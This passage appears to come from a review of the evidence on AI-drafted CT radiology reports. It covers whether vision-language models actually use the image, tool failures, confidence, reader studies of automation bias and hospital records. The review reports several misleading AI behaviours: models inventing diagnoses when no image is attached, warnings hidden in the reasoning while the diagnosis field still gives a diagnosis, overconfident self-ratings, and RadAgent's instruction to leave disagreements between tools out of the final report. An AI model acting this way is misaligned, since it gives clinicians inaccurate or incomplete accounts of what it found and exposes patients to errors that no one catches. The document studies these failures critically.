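Even if a tool's answer caused the conclusion, that answer may not have come from the finding in the image. Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* by inserting artificial nodules of 3 to 30 mm into 55 chest CT scans and asking seven models whether a nodule was present. For comparison, they made sham edits that added the same noise in the same place but no nodule.

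CT-Chat responded no more to the nodules than to the shams. It did not respond consistently to any of 30 real nodules transplanted from other patients. Yet on real CT-RATE scans it separated patients with nodules from those without at an AUROC of 0.71, and this did not change after Koser and colleagues removed the nodules. CT-Chat must have used something else in those scans that nobody has yet identified. NV-Reason-CT responded to 27 of the 30 transplanted nodules, and its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.82 when they removed the patients' own nodules.

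This result is serious for RadAgent because when its trace records that CT-Chat confirmed a nodule, CT-Chat did give that answer, but the nodule may not have influenced it. The result doesn't apply to every finding, since CT-Chat did respond, though weakly, to inserted pleural effusions.

A reliable response can also be too small to be useful. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, raised its nodule score for 94% of the inserted 20 mm nodules, but its AUROC was only 0.72. The average rise (μ) was 0.81 times the spread of scores between patients (σ), and Koser and colleagues show that:

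> AUROC ≈ Φ(μ ÷ (σ × √2)) = Φ(0.81 ÷ 1.41) = 0.72

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model's score goes up when a nodule appears, but many patients without nodules have higher scores to begin with.

In *ORGANIC-3D*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a cruder edit on chest and abdominal CT. They took findings that a model had reported correctly, erased the organ concerned and checked whether the model still reported them. The score is the share of findings the model dropped, minus the share it dropped when they erased an unrelated organ. On CT-RATE, CT-Chat scored 11% and NV-Reason-CT scored 67%. Their own model scored 97%, but they had trained it on edits of this kind.

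In another test, each model's findings were scored against the wrong patient's report. CT-Chat's F1 score fell from 40.5 with the right patient's report to 27.5 with the wrong one, so it would keep about two thirds of its score if scans were mixed up. NV-Reason-CT's score fell from 60.0 to 22.7.

### Blank and missing images

Passing a blank-image test is weak evidence that a model uses the details of a scan. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models on colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images. None of the models reported a lesion on a blank image, but they still reported 41% to 62% of the lesions that software had erased from real images.

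A blank image can also produce a false all-clear. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), five X-ray report generators wrote reports with no abnormal findings for a blank image. The paper calls this reasonable, because a blank image contains no evidence of disease. In a hospital it would be dangerous, because the referring doctor would assume that somebody had examined the patient's lungs.

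When the image is missing, general-purpose models tend to invent disease. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, and their explanations looked no different from those for real images. In the medical examples, which included chest X-ray and brain MRI but not CT, the invented diagnoses tended towards serious disease.

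*Hearsay* (2026) describes answers in which a warning that the image is missing appears only in the reasoning, while the diagnosis field still contains a diagnosis. If a hospital's software copies only that field into the record, the record will omit the warning.

RadAgent's instructions make this failure more likely by telling the agent that it already has the scan and must not ask the doctor for it. If a tool asks for the image, the agent has to rephrase the question, try another tool or move on. That makes sense when a tool fails temporarily, but if the file is missing, the agent will probably write a report anyway. An ordinary program should check that the scan is there, complete and from the right patient before the agent starts.

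### Unusual scans

Metal implants cause bright and dark streaks on CT, surgery removes or moves organs, and image noise and sharpness vary between scanners. Roschewitz and colleagues do not report separate results for any of these. CT-RATE includes a range of scanners and settings, but a failure on one may not show in an average over all of them.

Koser and colleagues' sham edits suggest that such differences matter. Their sham edit for pneumothorax added noise to part of the lung but no air outside it. In some conditions, the noise alone raised NV-Reason-CT's pneumothorax score in about three quarters of comparisons. Another model, Qwen3-VL, found large nodules but named the wrong side for 89% of them, apparently because it read the image as mirrored. Streaks from metal differ from added noise, so they need their own test.

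Some CT-RATE examinations have two volumes, and the patient's disease is the same in both. If a generator reports a nodule in one volume but not the other, at least one report is wrong. Counting these disagreements would be a useful experiment and would require no new reference reports.

Report generators can also do poorly on rare findings. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the 18 CT-RATE findings by how common they are. CT-Chat detected 21% of findings in the most common group and 3.5% in the rarest. The paper's own system, which runs a classifier before it writes, detected about 62% in both, so poor results on rare findings are avoidable.

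A report generator can perform much worse at an unfamiliar hospital. The chest X-ray generator in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored an F1 of 0.483 on its benchmark and 0.071 on scans from a local hospital. The local set had only 22 examinations, so the second figure is very uncertain.

### Failed and contradictory tools

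A faulty outline is one of the tool problems that can mislead an agent. The review *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists several others: picking the wrong tool or image series, passing along bad settings, and combining outputs that don't belong together.

The best measurements of how tool failures affect agents come from agents that work with patient records. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced six kinds of tool failure into tasks that each agent could otherwise complete. Depending on the model, the agents then failed in 32% to 68% of evaluations. Software that checked the tools' output raised the rate of safe success by 14 to 47 percentage points. No equivalent test of a CT reporting agent appears to have been published. RadAgent's developers recorded how often its tool calls succeeded but did not deliberately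 break the tools.

Besides the majority rule, RadAgent has an instruction to leave contradictions between tools out of the final report, so a doctor who reads only the report never learns that the classifier and CT-Chat disagreed. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) takes a better approach by instructing a chest X-ray agent with six tools to treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Tools can also agree because they share an error. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026), four models all missed the same nodule on 50.5% of real CT slices with nodules, so no vote among them could have recovered those nodules. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed the same nodule on 38.4% of the slices.

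### Repeated runs on one scan

Roschewitz and colleagues do not report how often RadAgent's findings change when it reads the same scan twice. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues repeated their tests three times, and CT-Chat's macro-F1 varied by only about 0.01. But findings on individual scans can change even when the average score is stable. For example, two runs can each miss 30 of 100 nodules and get the same score, even if they miss different ones.

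Lee and colleagues checked individual findings, using a model that always picks the most probable word. They covered one part of each chest scan and compared the new reports with those from a second run on the unchanged scan. Covering the relevant part removed 44.2% of the correctly reported hiatal hernias, while repeating the run removed none. This comparison separates the effect of covering part of the scan from random variation, which the hint test does not do.

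### Confidence and declining to report

RadAgent has no option to pass a scan to a radiologist without a draft when its report is likely to be wrong. At each step, its instructions allow it only to call another tool or give a final answer, and the answer has no field for confidence.

Asking a language model how sure it is does not solve the problem. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), models that checked the text of reports rated their own confidence from 1 to 5 and mostly chose 5. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that larger models and different prompts did not fix overconfidence on medical image questions, but adjusting the confidence scores afterwards with a simple formula reduced it. The usual formula, Platt scaling, normally keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so a hospital that declined the least certain 20% of scans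 would still decline the same ones.

The most detailed test on whole reports uses chest X-rays. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) had a small version of MedGemma rate each report from 0 to 10. The ratings' correlation with report quality was only 0.14 at first, but rose to 0.43 after training that rewarded accurate ratings. Agreement between several reports on the same image, which needs no such training, had a correlation of 0.33 with quality.

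Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained the model to rate individual sentences. Only a third of the sentences were rated 8 or higher, and the reference report supported 56% of these, compared with 42% of all sentences. Deleting the lower-rated sentences would also remove many correct findings, so they recommend flagging uncertain sentences for review. No comparable test of a CT report generator seems to have been published.

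The evidence on CT concerns simpler questions. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* ranked answers about lung nodules on single slices by a reliability score, which worked better than the models' own confidence. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of the answers cut the error rate from 40% to 25%, so 55% of the other half were wrong. The score did not help on questions about the nodule's location, and on questions about its size it could do worse than chance.

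A hospital should judge a rule for declining scans by the error rate in the reports that remain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a critical error. If the system declines 200 scans at random, it removes about 10 of those errors, so radiologists lose 200 drafts and the other 800 still have an error rate of 5%. The system's confidence is useful only if it identifies the drafts with dangerous errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which medical models rarely declined to answer when it mattered clinically.

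## Experiments with radiologists who edit AI drafts

Each draft the system does not withhold goes to a radiologist, and the patient's treatment depends on the version the radiologist signs. In a *reader study*, radiologists report on similar cases with and without the AI, and researchers compare their speed and the errors in their signed reports. In the CT studies so far, drafts usually saved time, and the signed reports were on average no worse. But none of these studies seems to have checked whether known errors in the drafts remained in the signed reports, so the share that radiologists catch is still unknown.

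### What a crossover study controls

In a *crossover* study, every radiologist works both with and without AI drafts. In the strictest version, each radiologist reads every scan twice, once in each condition. Half start with drafts and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. A gap of several weeks between the two readings, called the *washout*, gives the radiologists time to forget the scans.

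Comparing each radiologist's work with and without drafts matters because radiologists work at very different speeds. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, timed three readers on chest CT. Without drafts, the fastest reader had a median of 354 seconds per report and the slowest 904. With drafts, the fastest reader's median was 312 seconds. If that reader had worked only with drafts and the slowest only without them, drafts would have seemed to save about two thirds of the time.

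In a small test of *NV-Reason-CT*, two radiologists read ten CT scans, five of the chest and five of the abdomen. They always read each scan first without AI and then, after a short distraction, with the model's report. Reading time fell from 26 to 13 minutes, but because the order was not mixed, the radiologists had just examined each scan and would probably have been faster the second time anyway.

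Even a strict crossover study differs from daily work. The radiologists know that someone will check their reports, and they rarely face interruptions or a queue of waiting patients. A few sessions also can't show how carefully they would read after a year of mostly correct drafts.

### A pilot with planted errors

In a pilot by Acosta and colleagues, one board-certified radiologist and two residents each read the same 20 chest CT scans from CT-RATE. Each reader began half of the reports from a draft and half from a normal template. Readers saw each scan only once, so each reader's draft-based and template-based reports covered different scans. One of the 60 reports was lost.

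GPT-4, not a report generator, wrote the drafts. It put the findings from the original radiologist's report into a template and, in half of the cases, introduced one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission. The reporting software highlighted every abnormal statement in the draft, whether it was right or wrong.

AI drafts reduced the median reporting time by 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. The effect varied between readers, and one reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. An independent radiologist found 0.27 clinically significant errors per final report with drafts and 0.38 without, or about 8 errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29. This difference could easily be due to chance.

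These totals do not show that the readers caught the planted errors, because Acosta and colleagues did not trace each one. If 15 of the 30 drafts contained two planted errors each, there were 30 in all, and many may have been harmless. When Corbière and colleagues planted errors in CT reports, radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. At that rate, about 9 of the 30 errors in the pilot would have been significant. The 8 errors that remained in the final reports could include nearly all of those 9 or none of them.

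The simulated drafts were also unrealistically good in one respect, because their correct findings came from a radiologist who had already read the scan. The best CT generator in the RadMatch comparison found only 38% of the significant findings.

Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which develops software for CT reporting. One of the four, Pranav Rajpurkar, co-founded the company.

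### When the other readers are the standard

In 2025, a2z tested its own system, which checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for 63 findings, 16 of them acute, and writes draft text for them. In *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues had seven radiologists read 50 cases each, alternating every five cases between reporting with the drafts and without them. Every patient had at least one of the acute findings.

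The main result was an increase in positive agreement, from 0.63 without drafts to 0.86 with them. For each reader, the researchers derived a consensus on each acute condition from the other readers' reports. Positive agreement is the share of conditions present in that consensus that the reader also reported. Negative agreement, the equivalent for conditions absent according to the consensus, barely changed (0.97 without drafts and 0.98 with them).

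Some of those other readers had worked from the same draft, so they could share its errors. Suppose a draft wrongly reports a bowel obstruction. Four of the seven radiologists receive the draft and keep the finding, and one of the other three makes the same mistake without it. If each reader is compared with the majority of the other six reports, the obstruction counts as present in all seven comparisons. Positive agreement is then 100% for readers with the draft and 33% for readers without it, although the patient has no obstruction.

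If the draft leaves out a real finding and most readers follow it, the finding drops out of the consensus and no reader is marked down for missing it. The rise in positive agreement may still reflect better detection, since a good draft would also help radiologists find the same real disease. An independent reading of the scans, or later surgery and follow-up, would be needed to tell whether agreement rose because readers detected more disease or because they followed the same draft.

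The choice of standard can also change the measured amount of automation bias. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), an experiment with 50 medical images, participants wrongly followed the AI in 15.6% of trials according to the original labels. This rate fell to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent radiologist standard and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. In all the remaining cases of wrongly following the AI, participants accepted its failure to detect disease. The AI raised no false alarms on the clear negative images, so the experiment could not measure how participants would have responded to one.

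Rajpurkar and colleagues also found that radiologists felt more confident with drafts (2.63 against 2.27 on a three-point scale) and found the work less demanding (1.51 against 1.94), but overall agreement across the 16 acute conditions did not change significantly. The researchers built the system they were testing.

### Real drafts for chest and abdominal CT

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, tested their report generator in a crossover study with real drafts and a two-week washout. The study took place with six radiologists at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Three were junior, licensed for up to five years, and three were mid-level, licensed for five to ten years. The six radiologists reported on 40 chest and 40 abdominal scans, and two senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which had started from a draft.

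| Scan and readers | Mean time without draft | Mean time with draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, junior | 380 s | 272 s | 28% |
| Chest, mid-level | 539 s | 373 s | 31% |
| Abdomen, junior | 467 s | 392 s | 16% |
| Abdomen, mid-level | 443 s | 415 s | 6% |

On abdominal scans, drafts saved less time but improved the reports more. Completeness scores rose by about 11% and accuracy scores by about 9%. Wang and colleagues explain that the drafts drew attention to small findings such as kidney cysts, which the radiologists then had to check. In one chest case, Astra missed a small pouch in the wall of the windpipe and the unaided radiologist missed a tiny lung nodule, but their joint report covered nearly all the abnormalities.

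This is better evidence than the earlier pilot, but Wang and colleagues did not count how many of Astra's errors remained in the final reports, which is the number a hospital most needs. An average score can rise even when a report includes three more cysts but omits an early tumour. Astra's drafts also consisted mainly of abnormal findings, and the radiologists added normal statements from their own templates, so the results may not apply to drafts that already describe every other organ as normal. Several of the authors work for Alibaba, which helped to develop Astra.

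Aidoc's preliminary test, in which CT reports written with drafts had fewer important discrepancies, comes closer to measuring harm. But its average combines reports that began with a correct draft and those that began with a wrong one. Drafts could improve the average and still make radiologists worse at finding the diseases the software misses.

### Automation bias in simpler tasks

Automation bias can lead a radiologist who edits an AI draft to keep a false finding because the draft contains it, or to overlook a real one because the draft doesn't mention it. The best measurements of this bias come from simpler tasks than editing a CT report.

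Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, using mammograms. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each image was after seeing a suggested rating from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

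These percentages show what can go wrong, but they do not predict how often it will happen in a hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors who use AI and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs. That evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

A newer mammogram study is more relevant to omissions. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a set of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that radiologists who saw the AI's negative result looked at the cancers less often and for less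 time. They may therefore have missed some cancers because they searched less, rather than because they misjudged what they saw.

False alarms affected experienced readers less than inexperienced ones in a study of brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on MR angiography. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine readers assess 20 examinations with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the examinations included a false mark. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked sites as certainly normal. With AI, they rated only 7 as certainly normal and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 sites as certainly normal both with and without AI.

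The same software also helped the inexperienced readers, whose sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. But Kim and colleagues were testing false alarms, so their results don't show what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers assumed that the developers had tuned it to miss very few, and they weren't very worried about misses. Two said they would recommend follow-up for a marked site because of the legal risk, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm.

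Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI rather than a human. Their odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%).

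### How far these results apply to CT drafts

A false mark on an artery resembles a false positive sentence in a CT draft because both point to a place the radiologist can examine. An experienced radiologist will probably delete a sentence reporting a large pleural effusion that isn't there. A faint lung nodule or a doubtful clot is harder to dismiss, and the aneurysm study suggests that junior radiologists would keep it or order another scan more often than experienced ones.

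A CT draft can omit a finding, just as the mammogram software missed cancers, but the omission may be harder to notice. A mammogram usually has four images, whereas an abdominal CT can have more than 200 slices. To check the statement "the liver is normal", a radiologist has to search the whole liver, as they would without a draft. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias increased when advice was harder to check.

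The percentages from these mammogram experiments do not transfer to CT reports. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and in 47% in the newer study. Readers who noticed this may have become more careful than they would be with more accurate software. On the other hand, a mammogram rating is a single answer that a reader can accept as it is, while a radiologist who edits a CT report normally goes through the images organ by organ. Only an experiment with full CT drafts can show which difference matters more.

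### How many errors remain after review

The importance of the catch rate is clear from a simple calculation. Suppose 20% of drafts contain one significant error each, and the radiologist introduces no new errors while editing:

| Share of draft errors corrected | Signed reports with a significant error left |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 60% | 8% |

Most audits found significant errors in roughly 1% to 6% of radiologists' own CT reports. To stay within that range, radiologists would have to correct 70% to 95% of the errors in these drafts. A tired radiologist who caught 60% of them at night would leave more errors than most departments have in their reports now.

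The average catch rate can also hide poor detection of one type of error. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an unsupported finding, another 10% omit a real one, and radiologists catch 95% of the unsupported findings but only 60% of the omissions. The overall catch rate is 77.5%, but 0.5% of reports still contain a false finding and 4% still lack a real one, so omissions make up nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors.

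Current drafts probably contain more errors than this example assumes. In the RadMatch comparison, the best model on CT-RATE made 1.67 significant errors per report. If such errors occurred at random and radiologists corrected 90% of them, about 15% of signed reports would still contain at least one. The audits counted errors differently, so their figures are not directly comparable with this one.

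The calculation leaves out the main benefit of a draft, which is that it may include findings the radiologist would have missed. A full comparison has to weigh those extra findings against the draft errors that survive review. A reader study can measure both if researchers plant errors in real drafts, have independent experts confirm that each error is significant, and check whether it remains in the signed report. To measure a catch rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points, they would need about 140 planted errors. In practice they would need more, because one careless reader can miss many errors. They should report omissions separately.

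### Aids for checking a draft

Hospitals can do more than tell radiologists to be careful. The available safeguards differ mainly in whether they can reveal an omission:

| Safeguard | Can it reveal an unsupported finding? | Can it reveal an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scan before the draft | Yes | Yes |
| Highlighting abnormal statements | Yes, by drawing attention to it | No |
| Linking findings to the image | Yes | Rarely |
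| Automated checker that sees only the text | Only if the report contradicts itself | Only if one part of the report still contains the finding |
| Automated checker that sees the scan | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't share the drafter's errors |

Reading the scan before the draft gives the radiologist an independent opinion, but loses much of the time a draft could save. It may also protect less than expected against AI errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging experiment in which researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Some advice appeared before the radiologist's own decision and some after it. The least experienced readers followed the altered advice in 41.7% of cases when it came first, and changed their decision towards it in 38.3% when it came afterwards. For the most experienced readers, the rates were 30.0% and 28.3%.

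However, a rating is easy to change by one step. A radiologist who has written down a liver lesion is less likely to delete it just because the draft omits it, so reading the scan before the draft may work better against omissions in CT reports. As a compromise, radiologists could write down the answer to the clinical question and any life-threatening finding before opening the draft.

Highlighting the abnormal statements in a draft takes little effort. Acosta and colleagues did this for every draft in their pilot, so we can't tell from it whether highlighting helped. Highlighting draws attention to the abnormal statements, but a draft that omits a tumour usually contains an ordinary, unhighlighted sentence such as "no focal liver lesion" instead. Highlighting could therefore make omissions harder to catch if radiologists skim the rest of the text.

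Links to image evidence let the radiologist go straight from a sentence to the relevant part of the scan. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, tested this on chest X-rays. One radiologist reviewed 100 drafts with and without the image regions and reasoning behind them. The radiologist flagged errors in 11 drafts with this material and in 8 without it, but the median review time per draft was 42.5 seconds with it and 24.5 seconds without it. This is roughly ten extra minutes of review for each additional draft flagged. The benefit is uncertain because the test had only one reader and the difference was three drafts.

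The evidence on heatmaps, which colour the image regions that most influenced an AI's answer, is mixed. In the breast-imaging experiment, they reduced automation bias among the least experienced readers from 41.7% to 20.0%, but the most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one in six cases with altered ratings. The researchers had changed these ratings after the AI produced them, so a heatmap that still matched the original rating could have exposed the change. Heatmaps may help less when the AI itself makes the mistake, because the heatmap and the rating then reflect the same mistake.

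An older study with chest X-rays found that explanations gave clinicians almost no protection against biased AI predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with systematically biased predictions and 63.9% when explanations accompanied them. The difference was not statistically significant.

Automated checkers without access to the scan work well for finding errors visible in the report's text, such as the wrong side or a conclusion that contradicts the findings. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on 95,582 real reports, 70% of them on CT. The model found 99% of the reports that contained such errors, and 90% of its alerts were correct. On a harder set of 300 faulty reports, it identified and correctly classified 96% of the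 errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists. But it cannot detect a tumour that a draft leaves out of both the findings and the impression, because it checks only the text.

A checker that also sees the scan could find that tumour, but the published results fall well short of that. *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models judge proposed corrections to emergency CT reports on the abdomen and pelvis. The models received slices from the scan, the preliminary report and one suggested edit, and had to decide whether the images supported the edit. The best accuracy was 69%, compared with 48% for answering "agree" every time. In the best setting, only 34% of answers were also right about the type and urgency of the edit. The best scores came from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in late 2025, and newer models may do better.

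Checking AI drafts is also harder than the task Sun and colleagues gave the models, which was to judge an edit. A checker has to detect that something is missing without being shown an edit. If it raises many false alarms, radiologists will start to ignore it.

In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch also recommends showing users how probable each AI output is, explaining how the system reaches its answers, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Displayed probabilities can help only if they are lower for wrong statements than for correct ones. No study has yet shown that any of the safeguards in the table helps radiologists catch a larger share of the errors in full CT drafts.

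### What the AI-REPORT trial could settle

A larger trial of chest CT drafts, AI-REPORT, was due to start at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai on June 20, 2026. It aims to enrol 100 participants, according to Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* (2026), a copy of the trial's registry entry. The researchers expect to finish collecting the main data on December 31, 2026 and to complete the trial in February 2027. No results appear to be available yet.

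The trial has two stages. In the first, board-certified radiologists read the same old scans twice, once with an AI draft and once without, in random order and with a washout period in between. In the second, they use AI drafts for consecutive new patients in routine work. All radiologists must have at least three years of chest imaging experience after certification, so the results may not apply to residents, who seem more vulnerable to automation bias.

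Syfrah lists two primary outcomes. For the first, clinicians compare three kinds of report in pairs without knowing their origin: the raw AI draft, the report a radiologist wrote alone and the draft a radiologist edited. The better report gets 1 point, and a tie gives each 0.5. For the second, clinicians rate the importance of the radiologist's edits from 1 (minimal) to 5 (a critical correction that prevented wrong or delayed treatment). The summary also names time saved as a main question, but it is not a listed primary outcome.

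The comparisons could show whether clinicians prefer edited drafts to ordinary reports, and how far the raw drafts fall short. The edit ratings could show how often a draft needs a critical correction. But radiologists edit only the problems they notice. If a draft omits a tumour and the radiologist also overlooks it, there is no edit to rate, and the clinicians can't recognise the omission from the report alone. The listed outcomes include no independent reading of the scans.

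*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* used part of this approach in routine care. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient's chest X-ray separately, one with an AI draft and one without, before a senior radiologist finalised the report. Quality scores averaged 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. Differences between patients could not explain this result, because both reports covered the same patient. Such differences could affect the results of AI-REPORT's second stage if its reports with and without drafts cover different patients.

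The Zhongshan team has also registered a before-and-after study of chest CT drafts, with reporting time and quality as its primary outcomes. According to Syfrah (2026), the study will exclude scans for which the system produces no usable draft, including scans whose drafts are based on "critically flawed image analysis", which could remove some of the most dangerous cases. United Imaging Intelligence, a company that develops medical AI, collaborates on AI-REPORT, and two of its employees are study directors in both projects.

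The first stage of AI-REPORT could still provide the missing measurement of automation bias. For each scan, the researchers will have the draft and two reports by the same radiologist, one written from the draft and one without it. They could count how many of the real findings omitted from the draft the radiologist reported only when working unaided, and how many only when working with the draft. If the draft had no effect, ordinary variation between readings should make the two counts roughly equal. If radiologists reported 40 of these findings only without the draft and 15 only with it, the draft would have caused them to miss a net 25 findings. The team does not plan to share the participants' data, so it would have to do this analysis itself.

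## Records from hospitals and reported incidents

The reader studies on CT drafts were done under test conditions, and most covered fewer than 100 scans. A hospital that uses drafts every day accumulates records of tens of thousands of reports written under ordinary work pressure. Those records can show whether reporting became faster, but they are much less informative about errors, because an error is recorded only if somebody notices it.

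### Northwestern's CT drafts

Northwestern, an academic health system in Chicago, put AI-generated drafts of CT reports into its radiologists' reporting software as templates that they could select, check and edit. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) previews a conference talk on the results by Jonathan Huang of Northwestern. The analysis covered 52,230 CT studies, of which 41% showed the brain, 35% the abdomen and pelvis, and 21% the chest. Huang's team compared reports written with a draft between January 5 and April 15, 2025, with a random sample that the same radiologists had written without drafts just before that period. They estimated that a draft saved 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time. The share of reports with an *addendum*, a correction or addition made after signing, did not differ between the two groups.

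No full paper on the CT study appears to have been published. In June 2025, Northwestern University's *new ai transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025) announced "up to 80% efficiency gains" from unpublished follow-on work that also extended the software to CT. The average gain reported in the conference talk is less than a third of that.

If 5.7 minutes is nearly a quarter of the time a report took without a draft, that time was about 24 minutes. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, the median for a chest CT was under 10 minutes. Hospital records may include interruptions such as phone calls, so some of the recorded time was probably not spent on reporting.

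A bigger problem is that the radiologists chose when to use a draft. Suppose a radiologist reads equal numbers of simple scans, which take 10 minutes, and complex ones, which take 30. The average is 20 minutes. If the radiologist uses drafts mostly for simple scans, which make up three in four of the reports with a draft, those reports would average 15 minutes. That would look like a saving of five minutes even if the drafts saved no time.

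The comparison reports also came from an earlier period. Any other change around the start of January, such as different staffing or a different mix of patients after the holidays, would look like an effect of the drafts. A hospital could avoid both problems by having the software offer a draft for a random half of the scans and comparing all scans in the two halves, whether or not the radiologist used the draft.

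### Why equal addendum rates prove little

An earlier study by the same group, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), compared 11,980 plain X-ray reports written using AI drafts with 11,980 earlier reports written without them. The drafts came from a small one-step generator, not an agent. Reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. It did not change among radiologists who never used the drafts, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop. Radiologists rarely added corrections (addenda), doing so for 17 reports written with drafts and 16 written without.

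There were so few addenda that the true addendum rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to about twice the rate without drafts. The addendum rate also leaves out most errors. Addenda corrected about 0.13% of these X-ray reports, whereas audits of radiologists' CT reports usually find significant errors in 1% to 6%.

Suppose drafts raise the share of reports with a significant error from 2% to 3%, and somebody notices one error in 15 and corrects it in an addendum. In 11,980 reports, addenda would rise from 16 to 24, which could easily be chance, but about 120 more patients would have a report with a significant error.

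Drafts could even lower the number of addenda by making errors harder to notice. Radiologists often discover an old omission when they compare a new scan with the previous one. If the new report also begins with a draft from the same generator that omits the same lesion, the radiologist may miss it again.

Huang and colleagues used a better measure in their X-ray study, in which radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft. The ratings showed no significant difference in clinical accuracy between reports that had started from a draft and those that had not. The CT results in Carey's preview include no such blinded review.

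### Two Beijing hospitals with different results

In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied lung nodule software at two Beijing hospitals. The software finds and measures nodules on chest CT and writes text about them, but does not draft the rest of the report. Beijing Anzhen Hospital introduced it in January 2019 and Tsinghua Changgung Hospital in June 2021, so it predates current report generators.

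The study covers 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists, of which 78,701 are for chest CT. The other 106,343 are for scans of the head, abdomen and other regions, which the software did not affect, and serve as the comparison group. The study uses *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in drafting time for the other scans from the change for chest CT over the same period. The result is the effect of the software only if drafting times for both kinds of report would have changed by the same amount without it.

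Drafting time ran from the moment a junior radiologist loaded the images to the moment the radiologist submitted the report. These are the adjusted averages in minutes:

| | Chest CT, before | Chest CT, after | Other CT, before | Other CT, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 6.79 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.51 | +0.86 |
| Tsinghua Changgung, first year | 6.09 | 7.18 | 7.70 | 7.90 | +0.90 |
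| Beijing Anzhen, first year | 9.22 | 8.46 | 7.36 | 7.30 | −0.70 |
| Beijing Anzhen, second year | 9.22 | 6.63 | 7.36 | 7.39 | −2.66 |

The increase at Tsinghua Changgung was not statistically significant. At Beijing Anzhen, the time saved averaged 1.37 minutes over the whole period, and by the second year chest reports took 28% less time than before.

The overall increase of 0.86 minutes is misleading because it largely reflects a change in which hospital supplied the reports. Beijing Anzhen's chest reports had taken about three minutes longer than the other hospital's from the start, and its share of all chest reports rose from 21% before the launch to 75% after it. Weighting each hospital's own estimate by its number of reports gives a combined saving of about 0.3 minutes.

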